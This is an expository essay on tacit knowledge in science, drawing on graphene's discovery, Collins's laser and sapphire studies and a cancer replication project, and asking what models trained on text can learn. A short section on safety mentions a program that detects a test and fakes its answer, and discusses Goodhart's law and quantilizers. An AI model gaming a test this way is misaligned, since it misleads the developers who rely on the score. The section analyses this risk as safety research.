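# Tacit Knowledge and Unwritten Reasoning in Models Trained on Human Text

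## What does a model trained on human text imitate, and why does the answer matter?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly by people, including books, web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, such as a chemist's sense that a reaction has gone wrong. Scientists depend on it, and they also leave most of their reasoning and failures unwritten. Sociologists and historians of science had studied these omissions for decades before language models existed. The omissions now matter in practice too, because a program that learns from text has direct access only to what somebody wrote down.

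People who agree that papers omit most of the work can still disagree about how much a model loses as a result. Knowing what training does helps explain where they disagree.

### Pretraining and the human prior

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits each document into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training then adjusts these numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a document contains "we peeled the graphite with adhesive tape" and the model gave "tape" a probability of 80%, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. The average penalty over all the text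 is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so that the probability it gives "tape" matches how often writers use that word after the same preceding words.

A model that predicts text can write it through sampling, in which a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. The user's starting text, the prompt, narrows the likely continuations, so after a title and an abstract, the model continues as a paper would. The human prior is the probability distribution over human-like outputs that a model learns by predicting human text, before any further training. Commercial chatbots are then trained further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well.

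Nothing in the penalty refers to the author. It depends on the tokens alone. Call everything a scientist saw, tried, thought and abandoned a history, *h*, and call the document that came out at the end *d*. Pretraining fits the probability of documents, which adds up all the histories that could have led to each one:

$$P(d)=\sum_h P(h)\,P(d\mid h)$$

Imitating the scientist would mean matching *P(h)*, the way she moves from one situation to the next. Very different histories can end in the same paper, so a model could get the left side exactly right with a wrong account of the right side, or with no account of it at all. However, the best way to predict a document may be to model whatever produced it. Experiments are needed to find out how far training goes in that direction.

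### The discovery of graphene and the paper about it

Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms, the sheet that makes up graphite when many such layers lie on top of one another. Physicists at the University of Manchester isolated it, and two of them, Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, won the 2010 Nobel Prize for the work. The case is useful because both the paper and a frank account of the work exist. Geim (2010), in *Random Walk to Graphene*, his Nobel lecture, gave roughly this sequence:

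1. In autumn 2002 he needed a starter project for a new doctoral student, Da Jiang, and asked him to make graphite films as thin as possible. Behind the request lay three half-formed ideas: an old wish to change a metal's conductivity with an electric field, a feeling that he had come too late to the study of carbon nanotubes, and a review article which persuaded him that physicists still understood graphite poorly.
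2. Jiang worked for a few months with a polishing machine and ground away a whole tablet of graphite to get one speck about 10 micrometres thick, which is some 30,000 atomic layers. Geim had given him the wrong kind of graphite by mistake.
3. Oleg Shklyarevskii, a microscopy expert working nearby, overheard the teasing and brought over a piece of sticky tape with graphite flakes on it, allegedly out of a litter bin. Microscopists routinely cleaned graphite with tape and threw the tape away. Some of the flakes were far thinner than Jiang's speck.
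4. Novoselov moved flakes onto glass with tweezers and made electrical contacts with silver paint. On one crystal about as wide as a human hair, the tools for four contacts were a toothpick and the paint. The first device changed its resistance by several per cent under a voltage, and Geim dates his eureka moment to that result, and not to the tape.
5. Geim brought in oxidised silicon wafers for the electrical test. On them, unexpectedly, thin flakes showed interference colours, so the group could judge thickness by eye.
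6. Several plans led nowhere, among them one to etch the graphite into ready-made device shapes before peeling it.
7. *Nature* rejected the manuscript twice. Nine months passed between the first publishable results and acceptance by *Science*.

*Electric Field Effect in Atomically Thin Carbon Films* (Novoselov et al., 2004) opens its main text with the control of electronic properties by voltage and the long search for a transistor made of metal. One sentence explains that the films were made by "repeated peeling" of a particular grade of graphite and refers readers to the supplementary material for details. The next describes the approach as "highly reliable". The paper then covers resistivity, carrier densities and quantum oscillations. The main text doesn't mention the polishing machine, the wrong graphite or the litter bin, and the acknowledgements thank Shklyarevskii "for discussions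 and interest". These omissions aren't dishonest, because a paper exists to support a claim, and the claim about graphene's electrons does not depend on where the tape came from.

But someone who wanted to learn how to find the next graphene would miss a lot. The omissions fall into three groups, which most writers on the subject discuss in some form.

One is bench skill. Three years after the discovery, Geim and Novoselov warned in *The Rise of Graphene* that even with the exact recipe, finding a single layer takes special care and perseverance. Other groups had tried similar peeling and found only flakes 20 to 100 layers thick. Graphene could be invisible on a wafer with an oxide coating of 315 nanometres instead of the standard 300. The method was still "highly reliable" for people who had spent a year learning it. By 2010, Geim reported that his group found graphene on practically any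 substrate, so the need for an exact oxide thickness seems to have come partly from the searchers' limited practice.

Unwritten reasoning consists of the steps of thought, including wrong turns, that led to a text but do not appear in it. Examples include the three half-formed ideas and the decision whether to continue a side project or abandon it, which Geim describes as the hardest part of any such project. He says a feeling that is not yet an idea guides him into these projects.

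Journals also print successes and leave out failed attempts. Geim counted about two dozen side experiments over some fifteen years, of which three succeeded: levitating water (and a frog), a sticky tape modelled on gecko feet, and graphene. Someone who knew only the three successes would think that odd Friday-night ideas always work, when for Geim about one in eight did, a rate he considers extraordinarily high.

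Geim's Nobel lecture was also told from memory, years after the work and just after he had won the prize, and it does not quite agree with Novoselov's account. In the University of Manchester's *The ‘accidental’ Nobel Laureates* (2020), Novoselov recalls seeing people clean graphite, picking the tape out of the dustbin, and having a first device half an hour later. Geim says Shklyarevskii brought the tape and the first contacts followed within a couple of days. In Physics Today's *Nobel Physics Prize Honors Achievements in Graphene*, Novoselov credits the tape to a microscopy postdoc, which fits Geim's account better. So even when the process is published, a reader or a model may find two versions of it.

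### A strong and a weak form of the claim

Strasser, a software developer, stated the pessimistic view early and bluntly in *The Business of Extracting Knowledge from Academic Publications*, an essay from about 2021. He had spent many months building search and discovery tools for the biomedical literature, including a search engine that could filter studies by quantity and a program that looked for sentences confirming or contradicting a claim. Postdocs told him that some of the tools would have saved them months, but companies with money to spend were only moderately interested. He concluded that "close to nothing of what makes science actually work is published as text".

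His supporting examples are good. The chemical firm DuPont bought a patent for viscose rayon, an artificial silk, but could not make the process work and had to bring in the inventors as partners. He reports that chemists often describe a synthesis in as little detail as peer reviewers will accept, to keep a head start on the next one. He also watched an expert read a paper, going from the abstract to the last sentence of the introduction and then to the figures, an order that makes sense only to someone who already knows the field.

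Applied to language models, the strong form of the claim is that a model that has learned only from text can reproduce results and the way they are reported, but cannot do the work that finds new ones, because the process of discovery is absent from text. The argument holds only if that process is missing from the record and a model cannot reconstruct it from what is there.

Strasser's evidence partly supports the first premise and hardly bears on the second. He measured demand. Biotech firms declined to pay for his tools, and he gives several reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge: postdocs are cheap, free databases already hold much of what the papers contain, and many papers are bad. His tools also searched and sorted text for experts rather than learning to produce it. Experts, who already know what the papers leave out, gain little from having papers sorted for them, but this leaves open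 what a system that starts with nothing and reads everything could extract.

The weak form of the claim is that the written record contains the process but under-represents it, which makes it harder to elicit. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand passages about experimental physics shows the work as it happened. A prompt that looks like the opening of a paper will almost never elicit that kind of writing, because papers do not continue that way, but a prompt that looks like a page from a lab notebook might. If the weak form is right, better prompts or a modest amount of further training should bring out abilities the model already has. If the strong form is right, no prompt will help, and developers must find new data or let models learn by trying things.

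Graphene counts against the strong form, at least as a statement about all of science, because the process behind its discovery reached print in stages. *Two Dimensional Atomic Crystals*, published by Geim's group in 2005, explained why earlier attempts at peeling had missed single layers. The 2007 review added the warning about oxide thickness, and Geim's 2010 lecture, which is available on the web, described the wrong graphite and the dead ends. But this is about the most favourable case one could choose. Geim remarked that most parts of his story were not described anywhere else, and he told it because he had won a Nobel Prize, whereas an ordinary discovery gets only a paper.

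In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti take a position somewhere between the two forms. They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. Journals and books are the tip; notebooks, manuals and technical reports lie just under the water; and what people carry in their heads and pass on over lunch lies deepest. Models do not get even the whole tip, since only about 35% of the publications in one large index are open access, or a little under half if publishers' deals with AI companies are included. Some knowledge went unrecorded only because nobody bothered to write it down, and they see no barrier in principle to doing so. They think other knowledge cannot be put fully into words. The dispute over these kinds of tacit knowledge began well before language models.

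They also allow an exception for mathematics, where language models have solved some of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. They attribute such successes partly to mathematics being among the best documented of the sciences. Under the weak form, we would expect a model trained on text to get further where the written record is fuller. But computers can check many proofs mechanically, which lets developers also train models on mathematics by trial and error, so the successes may owe as much to this checking as to the written record.

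### Why safety researchers care

The question matters for AI safety because developers who want more than imitation train a model towards some measure of success, such as passing software tests or winning the approval of human raters. These measures are all imperfect, and Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. To see why, write the score as *S = V + E*, where *V* is real value and *E* is error. If the two are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, an attempt with score *s* has an average real value of *s*/2, so on average half of the score is error. Searching harder for high scores still finds more value in that case. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values, searching harder adds almost no value, and the top-scoring attempt owes nearly all of its score to a flaw in the measure. For example, a program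 might detect the test and fake the answer.

Some safety researchers propose limited optimisation, in which a system searches only mildly for high-scoring actions so that it exploits flaws in the score less. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, and the human prior is a natural choice for that distribution. Such a system mostly does things a person might plausibly have done, and strange exploits stay rare. But it is also limited to actions that the distribution makes reasonably likely. If the human prior includes the way scientists work, a mildly optimised model could do research roughly as people do. If it includes little beyond finished papers, the model would produce plausible papers, and developers who wanted discoveries would have to search harder or add a lot of trial-and-error training, which would bring back the strong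 optimisation they were trying to avoid.

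## What is tacit knowledge, and can it be written down?

The idea that scientists rely on knowledge they cannot fully state comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and again in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. He was arguing against the view that science consists of explicit rules that anyone could apply without personal commitments or judgement.

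Many of Polanyi's examples are physical skills. A carpenter driving in a nail keeps his attention on the nail. He is aware of the hammer too, but only as something that guides his hand, and he would find it hard to describe what his hand is doing. Kimble points out in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that Polanyi wrote more about the activity of knowing than about knowledge as a stock of things known. Polanyi thought that every explicit statement depends on something the reader brings to it. Without that, he wrote, words, formulae, maps and graphs are "strictly meaningless". A friend reading a traveller's letter about a journey understands it only by drawing on his own experience.

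This claim is stronger than the everyday one that scientists leave things out of their papers. If Polanyi is right, nobody can write down everything they know, because any further explanation also relies on what the reader already knows. How much a text conveys therefore depends on who reads it.

Polanyi applied the point to research as well as to carpentry. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, gives the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron. Millikan threw out many of his runs without offering any substantial reason, and according to Taber this brought his result much closer to the modern value. Taber contrasts this with cold fusion, which many laboratories at first reported repeating, though most later withdrew their claims. An experimenter's feeling that a run has gone wrong may be knowledge or bias, and often nobody can tell which until other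 people have done more work.

Examples like these make it plausible that tacit knowledge exists, but they don't show how often a lack of it stops one laboratory from repeating another's work. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, went to laboratories to find out.

### Copying a laser

As a master's student around 1970, Collins came across physicists trying to build a new kind of laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, which uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Higher pressure gives more power, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere an electrical discharge in a gas usually collapses into an arc, a narrow spark, instead of spreading evenly. In 1968, physicists at a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by using pulses that end before an arc can form. They sent the pulses across the laser instead of along it, which keeps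 the voltage manageable. Origin kept the work secret until early 1970, and after it was announced, laboratories elsewhere tried to build their own.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traces the spread of the technique. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built such a laser or were building one. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He then interviewed the scientists at length, toured their equipment, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the British had learned.

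The case suited him because it was easy to tell whether the laser worked. When it did, he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Money was not much of an obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Everyone who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one. Four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved a person moving for a long period. Two scientists described trying to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

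Collins's best explanation is that people who worked from print lacked information about the length of the leads, the wires that connect the large capacitor to the upper electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how long the wires are. Someone working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Physics Today quotes Collins as explaining that this made the lead too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

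Inductance is a conductor's tendency to resist changes in current, and longer wires have more of it. The time a capacitor takes to discharge through a wire grows with the square root of the inductance, so a lead with four times the inductance makes the pulse about twice as long. This matters because the laser works only if the pulse ends before an arc forms. The physicists were following a correct diagram, but they did not know they needed to think about the inductance of the leads.

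In a similar case from the 1974 article, a scientist at Origin noticed, thanks to earlier experience, that another group's laser worked because of a transformer's inductance, which everyone at the time considered insignificant. So even the inventors could not have written a complete recipe. One of the builders told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked.

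The electrodes had the opposite problem, because the written instructions were too strict. The laboratory that had the design passed on equations for the electrodes' curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory could not manage this, and Collins estimates that it might have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. The missing knowledge was that the accuracy didn't matter, which anyone who knew it could have written in one sentence.

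Collins's sample of seven laboratories was small and not random. He warns that the laboratories are untypical of science and probably favour his argument. The field was new, so nobody had picked up the knack as a student, and the work was experimental, so the knowledge it required was unusually visible.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The university groups feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas and move faster. Some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask missed the important details. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first, and a member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Part of what the journals lacked was therefore information the writers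 withheld, and its absence is not evidence that it could not be put into words.

Every group could also use the telephone, so one that got stuck had little reason to keep working from print alone when a call or a visit might solve the problem. A few failed attempts therefore don't show what a determined group could have done. Collins does not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. He notes that a group might reinvent it without reading anything, and that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building the advanced version.

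When Collins first published on the laser, a fairer test of written instructions had just begun. The *Review of Scientific Instruments* had carried an unusually complete article on the laser, with scale drawings, instructions for making the machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group set out to follow it, but began by telephoning the writers to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) still knew of nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone. He added that even long contact with a successful builder sometimes failed to pass on the ability, and that scientists could not tell whether they had acquired it until they tried.

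### The sapphire measurements

His later study is better evidence in one respect, because the people with the knowledge were trying hard to share it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed an attempt to repeat some Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as the quality factor, *Q*. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the strength of its vibration after *t* seconds is

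$$A(t)=A_0\,e^{-\pi f t/Q}$$

so a higher *Q* means a slower decay. The small crystals in this experiment vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At a *Q* of 400 million, the ringing takes about 53 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting strength. At 50 million, it takes less than seven minutes.

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported *Q* values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, but nobody outside Moscow had got above roughly 50 million. The difference mattered because physicists planning new detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, needed mirrors made of a material with a very high *Q*. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia had all tried to match the Moscow results, and some Western scientists had begun to doubt the Russian figures.

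The experimenters hang the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate with an electric field, and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. The vibration dies away sooner if energy escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, so mistakes nearly always make the result too low. The skill lies in removing these small losses one after another.

In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow group, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high quality factor. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They believed him because they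 had watched him work. He returned in 1999, and after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the group measured more than 100 million in mid-June. A Glasgow physicist who had been there later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

By watching Checkhov, the group learned several things that they had not got from print:

- He kept adjusting for days before he believed a result. The Glasgow physicists had been inclined to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed.
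- He pumped the chamber for about half as long as they did, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. This gave him many more attempts.
- He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made it less likely that the pendulum would vibrate at a frequency close to the crystal's and drain its energy.
- He used fine Chinese silk thread instead of steel piano wire, and greased it. One method was to rub a thicker thread with lard, wipe it, hang the crystal from it so that it left a faint track of grease, and then hang the crystal again on the fine thread. The other was to run the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

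The Glasgow group began greasing the thread by running it behind an ear. Only some people's skin was suitable, and the laboratory notebook began to include entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One physicist told Collins that he could judge the amount from the look of the band left on the crystal, but he could not say what the right amount was.

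Some facts count against the conclusion that no publication could have replaced Checkhov. In 1985 Braginsky and two colleagues published a book in English that recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram with a very short thread, although readers could easily have taken that for a simplified drawing. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, and an American group had measured high values in glass by a different method. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the twenty-year delay. Crystals vary, the Cold War had left Western physicists unsure how far to trust the Russians, and the Russians let others suppose that they had special crystals developed for the military.

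The evidence suggests that much of the method could have been published, and some of it had been. But the Glasgow group could not learn from reading which of the many small details mattered, how much care each one needed, or how long to keep trying before giving up.

Collins proposes a remedy for the last of these. Experimenters could state how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a success takes them now. In his invented example, the first result takes 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample then takes about seven runs. Such a note would fit into a few lines. He thinks scientists leave it out because, under the present conventions, admitting to difficulty looks like weakness.

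### Which kinds could be written down?

To sort out cases like these, the sapphire article divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. Collins defines it as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. He imagines two experimenters, A, who can do something, and B, who cannot. The answers in the last column of the table follow his descriptions, with some interpretation.

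| Kind | Why B lacks it | Example | Could A write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | A keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who volunteered nothing | Yes, at any time |
| Mismatched salience | A does not realise that B needs telling, and B does not know what to ask | The very short thread | Yes, once they notice the difference |
| Ostensive | B has to see it or feel it, because words and pictures fail | The right amount of grease | Not in words, though a measurement might do |
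| Unrecognised | A does it without knowing that it matters | The inductance of the transformer | Only after somebody has understood it |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | Forming sentences in one's own language | Disputed |

In the working paper that preceded the article, Collins (2000) gives another example of unrecognised knowledge. The violin maker Stradivarius passed on a varnish to his apprentices, but nobody appreciated the importance of its properties until about three centuries later. Tacit knowledge can also become explicit when scientists understand why a habit works and can describe it. Sometimes they go further and build the skill into a machine, so that users need neither the skill nor the description.

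Collins found none of the last and most mysterious kind of tacit knowledge in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared what he calls the language of science. So people could eventually write down most of the knowledge in his most detailed example, with the grease as the hardest case.

He later reduced the scheme to three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten because people keep secrets, assume that others already know, or never get round to explaining. The banister rail is an example, since the people who knew that rough electrodes worked had not told those who were struggling. This kind could be written down with more effort. Taber doubts that it belongs on the list, because a fact that A knows and B doesn't is explicit knowledge for A and ignorance for B. Taber seems right about the word "tacit", but relational knowledge matters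 greatly to anyone who learns only from documents, since it is the kind that more documents would supply.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. The mechanics are well known. A rider leaning at an angle *θ* and moving at speed *v* stays balanced by turning in a circle of radius

$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Polanyi gave a version of this rule in *Personal Knowledge* and remarked that it doesn't help anyone to ride. Riders cannot work it out while falling over, and their muscles have learned to make the right correction without it. Somebody can write this kind of knowledge down, in the sense that physics and physiology can describe what the body does. But a person who reads the description still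 has to practise. A computer that controls the handlebars can use the formula directly, so the barrier lies in the human reader and the text is complete.

Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins regards as a real mystery. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes his example of riding a bicycle in traffic. The rider has to understand what other road users expect, and those expectations belong to a society and change with it. Language is similar, since no individual decides what a word will mean next year. Individuals acquire such knowledge by living among the people who have it. Collins concludes that nobody can fully write it down, and that machines cannot acquire it because they do not take part in social life. He and Thorne have since applied a similar argument to language models' judgement about research.

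Taber finds the conclusion too bold, because if people can pick up the cues for how to behave in a given setting, someone could in principle identify those cues, describe them and program them into a machine. Collins would reply that the list never ends. In the 1974 article he illustrates this with the letter *x* in algebra. A student has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, and on any day of the week, but can mean different things in different equations. Every attempt to complete the rules becomes a list of every way people have used the symbol.

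### Too expensive, or impossible?

While Collins was studying what people could write down, economists were studying what they chose to. The choice matters in practice because a company can store, copy and sell written knowledge much more easily than knowledge in somebody's head. In the 1990s many economists began to attribute the success of firms and regions to their tacit knowledge. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, objected that "tacit" had become a fashionable label that obscured more than it clarified, and offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to it.

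Their term for turning knowledge into messages that others can use is codification. It requires a codebook, which is an accepted set of terms and rules that lets a reader decode the message. Kimble describes in detail the scheme they built on this idea. It divides knowledge into three kinds. The first has already been articulated, so it is codified. The second could be articulated but hasn't been. The third is beyond articulation, and the three economists set it aside as "not very interesting". They concentrate on the second kind and divide it again. In one part, nobody has ever made a record. In the other, a codebook exists but nobody seems to use it, often because the members of a group know it so well that they no longer look at it. An outsider sees them working without instructions and concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues think that many studies of tacit knowledge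 made this mistake.

Their criticism is somewhat convincing for the sapphire case. A book described the use of pork fat, but a visitor who watched Checkhov grease his thread without consulting the book might have thought the practice was pure craft. The criticism is less convincing for the laser, because the scientists who knew most could not explain which features made the device work.

The three economists argue that whether knowledge in the middle group gets written down depends on what people expect to gain from writing it and what it would cost them. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, had already divided the work into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it, and writing the messages. The first two steps are expensive, but once a field has its concepts and vocabulary, each further document costs little. Cowan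 and Foray argued that new technology was generally lowering all these costs, which implies that people would write down more of what they know.

Several critics replied. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, argue that the scheme neglects the difference between know-what (knowledge about the world) and know-how (skill). They also think people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of what made it useful. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, criticizes the very division between tacit and codified knowledge. He draws on biology and the philosopher John Searle to argue that Polanyi's rather vague idea has a sound basis in how brains produce conscious thought and speech.

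Kimble reports a logical objection from Paul Duguid, who studied how people share knowledge at work. If a message needs a codebook, the codebook is itself a text and needs another codebook to explain it. Either the series never ends or it stops at a reader who understands without one. This is Polanyi's argument again, and it shows that no text works without a prepared reader. It doesn't show that any particular piece of knowledge must stay unwritten, since readers differ in what they already know and a writer can write for the actual readers.

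A different weakness seems more important for science. Weighing the costs and benefits of writing something down assumes that somebody already knows it. The early laser builders didn't know that inductance mattered, so no payment could have persuaded them to write about it. They could have paid for more experiments and perhaps discovered that it mattered, but the cost of doing science is much larger and less predictable than the cost of describing it.

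The two sides are partly talking about different things, and the case studies support both. Costs and incentives explain the universities' secrecy, the short articles and the lack of any record of how many attempts a result took. They do not explain why the inventors of the laser misunderstood it, or why nobody could put the right amount of grease into words. Neither study measured the proportions, so there is no good figure for how much of the unwritten knowledge people could write down with enough money and effort. From these two cases, I think they could write down a good deal of it, since most of what Checkhov taught in Glasgow takes four bullet points to describe. But a description that seems adequate to someone who has seen the method may not be enough for someone who hasn't.

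### What more text could add

The answer matters for language models because it determines what collecting more writing would achieve. Where people left something out because of effort, expense, secrecy or convention, the remedy is simple in principle. Developers could obtain notebooks, manuals and internal reports, or pay scientists to write more, and so include the missing knowledge in a model's training data.

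Unrecognised knowledge is harder to capture, because no scientist can write it down on request. Ordinary records may still contain traces of it. Suppose forty groups had each published the full dimensions of their laser and whether it fired. Before anyone had thought about inductance, a careful reader might have noticed that lasers with long leads tended to fail. The reader would need the failures too, because nearly all the working lasers would have had short leads, leaving little to compare.

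People can leave evidence of a rule in text without writing the rule down. Collins and the economists had little need to discuss this, because they asked whether a person can state what he or she knows. Pretraining does not require such statements. A model learns from what people produce using their knowledge, and some kinds of tacit knowledge have left an enormous amount of evidence in text. The clearest case is the ability to form acceptable sentences, which Collins used as an example of his most mysterious kind of tacit knowledge. He wrote in 2001 that people can pass it on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Nobody has ever written out the complete rules of English, yet language models produce fluent English after training on text. So a model may be able to learn something even if nobody can state it.

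This weakens the argument from collective tacit knowledge, at least for the parts of social life that people conduct in writing, but doesn't refute it. Collins could answer that a model's copy of the language stops at the date its training text ends, while a speaker goes on taking part in the language's changes. He also distinguishes interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently about a practice, from the ability to carry it out.

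Text contains much less evidence about bench skills than about grammar, because every page of English shows its grammar but hardly any page shows the right amount of grease. The physicist in Glasgow learned to judge the amount by greasing a thread, looking at the band it left, measuring the *Q*, and repeating this many times. A notebook entry about whose grease was on the thread preserves a little of that experience. To preserve more, the group would have had to photograph or measure each band and record it next to the result, including the low results.

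## What does a published paper leave out about how the work was done?

The Glasgow physicists could write to Moscow, but most readers of a scientific paper have only the paper. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 highly cited and widely read papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, recorded what information the papers lacked and what happened when the project tried to fill the gaps.

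### Recipes with missing lines

The papers came out between 2010 and 2012, 46 of them in the Nature and Cell families of journals. For each experiment, project staff read the paper and its supplementary files, drafted a step-by-step protocol, and sent it to the original authors with questions. They then submitted the protocol to the journal *eLife* for peer review, and laboratory work began only after the journal had accepted it.

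The staff could not write a complete protocol from the paper alone for any of the 193 experiments. They graded how much they had to ask:

| Clarification needed | Experiments | Examples of what the paper lacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Few | 17 | Catalogue numbers; how densely the cells were growing |
| Some | 77 | |
| Moderate | 60 | The amount of DNA or virus added to the cells; how to detach the cells for sorting |
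| Strong | 29 | How to grow the tumours in mice |
| Extreme | 10 | The number of cells injected into each mouse; the days of measurement; how to calculate the reported ratios |

Somebody in the original laboratory presumably knew nearly everything in the last column and could have typed it in a few lines. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. Scientists leave such things out for ordinary reasons. One group left an extra assay out of its paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures. David Crotty, who had edited a journal of biological methods, recalled in the discussion under The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible research a cautionary tale* (2014) that getting scientists to write up their protocols was "like pulling teeth", even when the article would count towards their careers.

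When asked for details, the authors were extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never answered. One reply was that "a standard procedure was used". Larger requests got only slightly less help (a correlation of −0.20), so the size of the request explains little of the difference.

With enough effort, people can write down most of the missing details. *Establishing Institutional Scores With the Rigor and Transparency Index* scores papers on how fully they report their methods. The original cancer papers averaged 3.40, and the project's own replication reports averaged 7.61.

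But the fuller protocols often failed too. The project's laboratories started 76 experiments, each with a peer-reviewed protocol and often with the original materials. Only 25 ran as written. The other 51 needed changes, from a new antibody concentration to a different source of tumour cells, and the laboratories made all the necessary changes in only 21 of them. In one experiment, they followed the original timetable and injected mice with cancer cells engineered to glow, so that they could track the disease before giving a drug. The mice became ill but did not glow, although the cells had glowed strongly before the injection. The team solved this by selecting the brightest cells and running a pilot study to find a timetable that worked. In another experiment, at least 80% of the cells had to take up a gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions without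 reaching that level, and gave up because of the cost.

The project completed 50 of its 193 experiments, but that figure does not measure missing knowledge, because money ran short, some authors would not share materials, and one legal agreement to transfer a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year. The 51 troubled protocols are more relevant, but they have several possible explanations. Errington and colleagues suggest that the original laboratory may have accidentally left out a step, that the replicators may have made a mistake without noticing, or that the result depended on something nobody had identified. The original finding may also have been wrong. The project's figures cannot show whether these failures reflect missing craft knowledge or bad science, so readers will interpret them according to what they already believe about bench skill. Settling the question requires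 a case in which somebody tracked down the cause.

### A year spent on one step

Hines, Bissell and colleagues described such a case in *Cell Reports* in 2014. Mina Bissell's laboratory at Berkeley and a group in Boston were both breaking breast tissue into single cells and sorting the cells by type with fluorescence-activated cell sorting, in which a machine reads glowing labels attached to each cell. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, the two groups used the same tissues and protocols but could not get similar results whatever they tried. They spent a year examining the process and found that the cause was how fast each laboratory stirred the tissue while breaking it up.

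A reader commenting on the story added that comparing the written protocols had not revealed the difference, and that the groups found it only by doing the experiment side by side. They probably took so long to suspect stirring because it is such a basic part of laboratory work. This fits what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, since each group could have written down its stirring speed but had no reason to think it mattered.

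Another commenter, who was working on the cancer replication project, thought the appeal to "good hands" was a terrible argument. He said a marker is useless if only one person with one technique can detect it, and a real one should show up by several methods. He also said that the studies his project had chosen used only the molecular biology that students learn in their first year. His first point is good, but the second looks much weaker now, since two-thirds of the protocols later needed changes.

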